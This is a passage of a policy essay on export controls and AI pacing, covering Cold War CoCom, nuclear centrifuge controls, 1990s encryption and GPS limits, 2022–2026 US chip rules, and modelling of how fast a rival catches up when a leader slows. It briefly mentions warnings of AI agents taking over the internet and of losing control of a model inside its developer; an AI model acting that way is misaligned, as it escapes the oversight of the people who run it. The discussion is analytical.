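The longest trial of the allies-versus-adversaries strategy was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its Western European allies set it up in 1949, and Japan joined in 1952. Members kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to the communist bloc without each other's consent. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish a member, yet it lasted until 1994.

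Soviet computing fell behind the West's. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and the first copies appeared about seven years after the originals. In the 1980s, Western estimates put Soviet microelectronics a few years to a decade behind. But central planning would probably have caused a lag even without export controls, and nobody has convincingly separated the two causes.

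The worst known leak came from companies in member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines with Norwegian control systems, and described them falsely on the export papers. Soviet shipyards could use them to shape quieter submarine propellers. Historians still dispute how much the machines helped, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that American export controls also cost the US economy about $9 billion in 1985. Gallagher and colleagues judge that Cold War controls on conventional military technology had limited success and uneven support.

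Nuclear suppliers have had an easier task, since few civilian industries want the equipment they restrict. Much of their effort has gone into restricting gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter atoms a bomb needs. Pakistan got its start in centrifuges when the engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took designs and the names of suppliers home in 1975. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

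The physicist R. Scott Kemp reviewed centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries for a 2014 article in *International Security*. He found that most had built working machines without foreign help, and often without the restricted materials and tools. He concluded that many developing countries could make a simple centrifuge good enough to enrich uranium for weapons. If he is right, export controls don't explain why so few countries have the bomb. Lack of interest would explain more, which would strengthen the case for cooperative management.

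Libya and Iran offer some evidence on the other side. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts from Khan's network, but it lacked engineers and never got a plant working before it gave up the programme in 2003. Iran received designs in 1987 and did not enrich uranium in a linked set of centrifuges until 2006. Controls on parts were only one reason for that delay, but 19 years is a long delay for a temporary measure. The general finding by Gallagher and colleagues, that denial has slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them, fits both Kemp's cases and these two.

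### Encryption and GPS in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995, a French researcher used other people's idle computers to break a 40-bit message from the Netscape web browser in eight days. The 128-bit key that Netscape offered customers in the United States has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

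The export limits didn't keep strong encryption in the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon circulated abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books, and volunteers overseas later scanned in the printed code of a newer version. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the limits in January 2000.

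In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade encryption keys, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them. The export policy had done little to keep strong encryption from foreign governments, and 15 years after it ended, ordinary users still had a security hole because of it.

GPS was more promising, because the United States owned every satellite. The Pentagon added errors to the civilian signal that limited its accuracy to about 100 metres, but military receivers could remove them. In the 1991 Gulf War the American army didn't have enough military receivers, so soldiers used civilian ones and the Pentagon temporarily turned the errors off.

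Engineers also found a way around the degradation that required no secret information. A receiver at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives, work out the error and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. Although the US government was degrading the signal, its own Coast Guard built a network of such stations for shipping, which reduced the error to 10 metres or less. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could block the civilian signal in a particular region instead.

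### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

AI chips are more like CoCom's milling machines than encryption software, because few companies can make the best ones and they can't be copied by scanning printed code. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. By then Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the revision covered those too.

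Chinese companies could still rent advanced American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered chips rented to such an entity.

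In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide market for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence to export these chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while officials would normally refuse licences for the most sensitive countries. The rule also restricted exports of weights for the most advanced closed models.

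The caps were a compromise between American companies, which wanted to sell to big data centre projects in other regions, and officials, who wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the means of building and running the most capable systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) adds that another aim was leverage in deals with individual countries. Within a week of that article's publication, in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most companies would have had to comply two days later. The administration did not replace the rule for 18 months.

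In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they sold to American customers, and laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing also set limits to help Chinese chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

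Nvidia stopped these shipments to China in November without giving a reason. The sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A control can slow the frontier by cutting the income that pays for research, but losing 2% of revenue will hardly slow it. The loss is larger when compared with free trade, under which Nvidia could also sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

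### The rules in force in December 2026

A new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The list covers 22 countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

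The limit is low for training but fairly high for other uses. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The same chips could serve a great many users of a finished model. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company can't train a large model by pooling chips across them. It could perhaps still rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough for running models.

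Exporters must also obtain evidence that the data centre checks who ultimately owns its customers. If the operator can't or won't provide it, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

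A US rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, though American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Exports to the United Arab Emirates face a similar requirement, with an exception for approved organisations. The rule tightens control over hardware, but it also formally cancels the diffusion rule, including the general licence requirement for model weights, the files that leak most completely.

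It isn't clear that the Bureau has the legal power to do all this. For years it had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. The Bureau now says the 2023 rules already barred much of this renting, which would mean many companies have been breaking them without knowing it.

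Enforcement will depend on data centre operators in places like Malaysia finding out who is behind each customer. Even so, the rule seems to have hurt Chinese companies. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that it "sets everyone back in China", though he has an interest in discouraging further controls.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Anthropic had published details of its attacks on HAWK and shortened AES in July, but this time neither company named the affected algorithms or explained its methods. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable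 models and added safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

America's National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research or confine it to small teams, according to Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that these teams would have coordinated closely with the agency. A pause would have slowed the research. Confining it to small teams would mainly have limited who knew the results, though fewer people would probably also have found less. The companies did not agree to slow the research. They appear to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, they argue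 that adversaries will make similar discoveries whether or not legitimate researchers slow down, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

The argument is stronger here than it would be for a weapon, because a mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a new pathogen exists only if someone develops it. Defenders can also switch to newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, which don't share these weaknesses. Keeping the methods secret works if the delay before an attacker gets them, *d*, is longer than the time defenders need to switch. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward by several years and plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will surely take longer, so the success of this diffusion control depends on how quickly they adopt the new standards.

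Nobody knows how long *d* will be. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too, now that it knows there is something to find. A foreign intelligence service might steal the methods, or the models that found them. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic today and read it once they have a method, so the methods must stay secret for as long as the contents of messages already sent matter.

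## What happens to a rival when the leader slows

The comparison of slowing with export controls assumed that a Chinese company eight months behind would stay eight months behind while the American company took longer over its model. That holds if the Chinese company only imitates. If it relies entirely on its own research, it keeps its old pace and gains a month for every month the American company loses. Real followers both imitate and do their own research, so when a leader slows, its rival probably slows too, but by less.

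Amodei, whom Qian quotes, treats the American lead over China as the limit on slowing. But the lead, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, may be the wrong measure. The limit on a slowdown is catch-up time, meaning how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped there. Catch-up time can be much longer than the lead when the follower learns a lot from the leader.

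### The follower's two sources of progress

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

If A is the leader's level, B is the follower's level and *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, then dB/dt = *a* + δ(A − B). Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The second term falls to zero when the follower catches up, because it has nothing left to learn from the leader. The follower's own research speeds up over time as it gets more computers and its better models help with the work.

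Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower, six months behind, starts at −0.0585. Each month the follower gains a fraction δ of the gap by learning from the leader, and Gan sets δ at 0.1063. In the first month, the follower therefore gains about 0.0062 (0.1063 × 0.0585) this way and about 0.0014 from its own research, so about 81% of its progress comes from the leader.

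Now suppose the leader stops. Working through the equation with Gan's values gives these monthly rates:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Gain from own research | Gain from learning | Share learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0% |

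The leader covered this stretch in six months because it was speeding up, but the follower needs twelve. The follower starts at the pace the leader had six months earlier and then slows down, because it has less left to learn and its own research doesn't grow fast enough to make up the loss. It covers the first half of the gap in under five months and takes more than seven to cover the rest.

If the follower's own research stays constant, the ratio of its catch-up time to the lead is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the follower's gain from learning divided by its gain from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that learns almost nothing takes about as long as the lead to catch up. Catching up takes twice as long as the lead when *u* is about 3.9.

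These values are based on judgment rather than measurement. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the American lead was 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took six months and twelve months as targets and solved for the δ and the research speed that produce them. The 81% is calculated from the twelve-month target, so it isn't evidence for that target. In the constant-speed version, a twelve-month catch-up time would imply that the follower borrows 94% of its progress if the lead is four months, but 58% if it is eight.

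### The limits of slowing alone

A follower never overtakes a leader that slows down but still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the top of the scale first.

With constant speeds, the gap approaches (*v* − *a*) / δ, where *v* is the leader's speed. If the leader advanced by 0.004 a month and the follower's own research stayed at 0.0014, the gap would shrink from 0.058 to about 0.024 and settle there. The leader would still be ahead, but if it later discovered a danger and wanted to stop, it would have less time before the follower caught up.

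In Gan's scenario, the minimum speed the leader needs to stay ahead is low. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so the leader can stay ahead with 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The leader can slow this much mainly because the scenario assumes a follower that can do little by itself.

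Some safety rules also raise the risk to the world if the rival keeps racing. Gan assumes that a leader developing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and calculates an 80% chance for a full-speed race between two countries. A monthly risk ceiling cuts the leader's risk to 65% but raises the global risk to 97%. Allowing developers to use only older models for AI research, a rule that resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, cuts the leader's risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

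Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower can then catch up at the most dangerous stage, and Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research, 25% to safety and the rest to serving customers, the global figure falls to 41%.

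AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because each month of delay is worth more when the danger is greater and capable models can help with safety research. That seems right if the leader has no close rival, or if the rival is bound by the same rules. Gan's result applies when the rival is racing. AI Futures Project also accepts that slowing down earlier may be better if competitors can easily steal or copy models.

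A twelve-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, does best in Gan's comparison and lowers the global risk to 29%. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches the top of the scale, for example because the winner can protect everyone. If each country stays dangerous until it gets there itself, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, the risk is still 62% after the same pause. The rival's knowledge of safety then matters more than the leader's delay, which is a reason to publish safety research even without an agreement.

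### Ways to lengthen catch-up time

Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while better security reduces δ. When catch-up time is twice the lead, cutting either the follower's research speed or δ by 10% adds about 0.6 months to catch-up time. Gan also calculates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, cutting its own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5, and halving δ lengthens it to 14.9. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these cuts would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

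The equation probably understates the effect of chip controls, because followers also need chips to use what they learn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new methods would need a training run of perhaps three months to apply them.

It also understates the value of security, because a thief who copies a finished model closes the whole gap at once instead of a tenth of it each month. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead illusory as long as China could steal most of it overnight. AI Futures Project concludes that slowing capability work while rushing to improve security might leave the United States further ahead when AI surpasses human ability than racing with weak security would. This is one of the better arguments for slowing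 unilaterally, provided the companies use the time to improve security.

### Estimates of the American lead

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Many other estimates are similar. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and Dan Wang gives the same range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported a gap of three to six months in October. Mozilla gave the same range in September for downloadable models, which include many Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At the low end, Axios cites Stanford's AI Index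 as finding that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality.

One reason for the spread is that companies release models only every few months. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model in July that matches an American one from January, making the gap that day six months. If the company's previous best model matched an American one from the previous September, the gap a day earlier was ten months. An average over three years smooths out these jumps, while a calculation made on one date can fall when the gap is unusually wide or narrow.

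Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. When the leader is improving quickly, a large gap in points can amount to only a few months. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

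All these figures measure leads. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls the lead the backward-looking gap and catch-up time the forward-looking one, and notes that catch-up time is a forecast. Because it depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI will speed up research, people usually quote the lead, even in arguments about slowing down, where they need catch-up time.

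### How much China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another. They can train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also use methods that others have proved, steal methods, or hire people who know them. Some of the gain comes from waiting, because specialised training data that is expensive when new may sell for far less a few months later.

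The best estimate of distillation's total effect comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

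The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the expected lead. Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, which would give an expected lead of about ten months, and Wang's figure of seven times would give about nine. Chinese companies would then have recovered only two or three months. The ratios measure different things, and the compute that the leading companies can use is probably the most relevant, but "half" is a rough figure.

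These numbers provide a partial check on Gan's figure of twelve months, which falls towards the upper end of the range they imply. If Chinese companies working entirely alone would be 13 months behind, they should need at most about 13 months to reach the level of an American industry that stopped today. They would need more than the seven months by which they now trail, because they would have less and less to learn from American companies.

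Gan may also underestimate the follower's research speed. By his own rule, speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do research at a quarter of the leader's pace, about twice what he assumes. He reports that a follower at 27% of the leader's pace, still six months behind and moving equally fast at the start, would catch up in about nine months. A range of nine to twelve months seems more reasonable than exactly twelve.

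People disagree most about distillation. It clearly works on a small scale. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. For broad ability, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation is equivalent to having several times more compute, but not the ten times more that many Chinese companies would need to match their American rivals. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that cutting it off would not slow Chinese companies much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help companies catch up faster but calls the impact of the known cases very mixed.

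Anthropic is on the other side of this dispute and has a commercial interest in it. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since tightened its defences. It says early evidence suggests they have cut this collection by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them.

That should test how much distillation matters. If it is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months as new Chinese models appear. If the gap stays near seven months, distillation mattered less than the institute thinks. The effect of the defences will be hard to isolate, because Washington also tightened the rules on renting chips within weeks of their introduction. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap might grow to nine months, and that the Chinese company Zhipu has reportedly delayed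 releases because it can get fewer advanced chips.

Rivals can also follow a leader without distillation. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. They had learned that such models were possible, and defences against distillation can't hide that.

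### Compute limits and release delays

If the government limits the compute that American companies use for research, the leader advances more slowly. The follower can still learn from everything already released, so its progress hardly changes at first. It slows down only as the gap closes, so the leader loses part of its lead.

Limiting compute may shorten the American lead only modestly. By the institute's numbers, halving American compute would shorten it by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Parrack thinks the United States could go further. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with less than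 a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Parrack acknowledges the objection that China could reduce this advantage by pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes a scenario in which one national Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The American company would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which by the square-root rule would give it about 1.2 to 1.4 times the research speed. A limit that looks safe now, with China's compute split among companies, might not be safe if China pools it.

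Under release delays, American companies keep improving their models but hold each one back for longer, so Chinese companies lose access to the newest ones. In the equation, the follower learns from the best released model instead of the best one in existence. If the released model is only half as far ahead of the follower as the best existing one, the gain from learning in Gan's opening month falls from 0.0062 to 0.0031, and the follower's total progress falls by about 40%. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it.

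That makes these measures attractive to anyone worried mainly about China. They do much less for someone worried about losing control of a model inside the company that built it, because the frontier advances as before. They also limit only what the follower learns from released products, and a spy or departing employee can take an unreleased method. The benefit is therefore smaller if leaks matter more than the institute's focus on distillation suggests.

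### When controls push a rival to innovate

Critics say a rival under chip controls learns to manage without the leader. Beijing is limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 and spending heavily on self-sufficiency in every part of AI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

A similar argument applies to distillation, or training on other companies' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from doing this, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost also paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to "truly surpass" the leader. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a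 follower" unless it became more original. If they are right, American companies that stop their rivals from copying may be helping them.

In the equation, cutting δ would then raise *a*. With Gan's values, if better security halved δ, the follower's own research would have to run about 50% faster to bring catch-up time back down to twelve months. That is possible over several years but seems unlikely within one, because the shortage of chips that makes researchers inventive also limits how many ideas they can test. Epoch AI accepts that scarcity encourages efficient and risky experiments, citing DeepSeek's methods as examples, but still expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as fast, since they can run more experiments and pay for the best people. These companies can also copy the follower's inventions, especially when the follower publishes its models.

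China's progress toward self-sufficiency in chips is also slow. Leading Chinese AI developers have never mainly used domestic chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, although Chinese hardware is improving. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time, but named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle.

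The effect of controls on Chinese innovation is therefore a weak objection to using them to support a one-year slowdown. It is a much stronger objection if the United States plans to slow down for five years and rely on the same controls throughout, because by then China may have its own chips and less need to follow another country's lead.

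## The national security argument against restraint, premise by premise

If China needs nine to twelve months to catch up, the United States could slow its AI developers for part of that time and still be ahead. American officials ruled out even a short slowdown. On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He seems to have been answering people who object to data centres near their homes, but within a week other officials used the same reasoning against a slowdown.

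In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival will not slow down.
2. If we slow down, we will therefore lose the lead.
3. The lead gives its holder decisive or lasting power.
4. Losing it to this rival would be worse than the risks of going fast.
5. So we should not slow down.

People can accept this argument without thinking AI is safe. Someone who believes everything Amodei wrote about AI agents taking over the internet may still think the danger would be greater if a less careful government developed advanced AI first. That makes the argument harder to answer than the claim that the risks are imaginary, although politicians often make both together.

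### What Washington and Beijing said

One premise is that China will not pause even if the United States does. Bessent put this most plainly, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying on 15 September that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Another premise is that winning in AI brings decisive power, which Trump put as "Whoever wins AI, wins". He called the warnings about AI "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He was less consistent on guardrails. He told CBS News "We can put guardrails", as TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports, but he warned in a post that more guardrails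 could undermine the American lead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

Johnson and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would both let companies slow down voluntarily. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because the US lead would shrink by the same amount whether companies slowed down by choice or by law. Either the two men expect companies not to slow down, or they object mainly to the government making the decision. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that officials in the administration disagree, with some wanting stronger safety measures and others fearing that regulation would stifle innovation.

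On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry answered the calls for a slowdown by urging all countries to develop AI openly and inclusively. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's Global Times, quoted several Chinese experts who thought Amodei and Trump both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi points out that Amodei also asks in his essay for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a plan to slow China first.

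Beijing has put development first for years. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, a Chinese vice-minister said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reads this as a warning against restrictive rules, and adds that China's official proposals on AI governance oppose anything that might contain its progress. Victor Gao, of a Beijing think tank, said in September that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao and the experts in the Global Times are not officials, and the newspaper chooses whom to quote, so their remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders think.

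### Will the rival refuse to slow down?

China has so far refused a request from American companies. It did so a day after the American president had rejected the same request, and it was responding to an essay that also proposed new restrictions on China. Nobody knows how China would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

The Chinese government will give up some speed in AI to keep political control. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment before companies release chatbots to the public, and Abiri reports that this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. The assessments mostly concern political content and delay releases rather than research, so they are weak evidence that China would slow frontier AI development.

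Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the hawkish case against an AI treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They think China wants a treaty because it would cheat while American courts made the United States comply, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

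China could have welcomed Amodei's essay in September but didn't, which fits poorly with the idea that it would gain from a general slowdown. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Beijing likes organisations it can run, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in 2025, and dislikes limits that would bind it. That reply is plausible and supports the premise that China will not agree to slow down. But China may slow down without agreeing to, because a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn when the leader slows.

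Governments have also been badly wrong about what their rivals were doing. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellite photographs showed almost no missiles, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States already had several dozen.

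The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many they were building, and the highest figures came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. The mistake contributed to an expensive US buildup, which reached more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for having fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States.

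Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The missile gap is therefore a reason to find out what China is building, rather than to assume that fears about China are exaggerated. This should be easier than assessing Soviet missiles was in 1958, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them.

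### Would slowing down cost the lead?

A short slowdown would use up only part of the lead. Abiri separately objects that safety rules need not slow companies much. The belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls "Regulation Sacrifice," assumes among other things that oversight causes a large delay.

Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and this cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed and funded the process in 1992, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. He concedes that badly designed rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

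These cases show that good regulators are faster than bad ones, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month review would last longer than China's average lag of seven months. The better lesson from the drug agency is that money, staff and fixed deadlines can remove most of the delay from a safety test. That helps people who want AI models tested before release, but does little for supporters of pacing, who want the delay itself and have to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

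### How much power does a lead give?

Abiri also doubts that a lead lasts long enough to be worth much. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, open publication and researchers who take what they know to new jobs. Qi cites a more recent gap of 2.7%.

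Percentages like these are a poor measure of how powerful a model is. Two models can be almost equally pleasant to talk to even if only one of them can hack into a bank. Measured in months, the American lead has not disappeared in the way Abiri's figures suggest.

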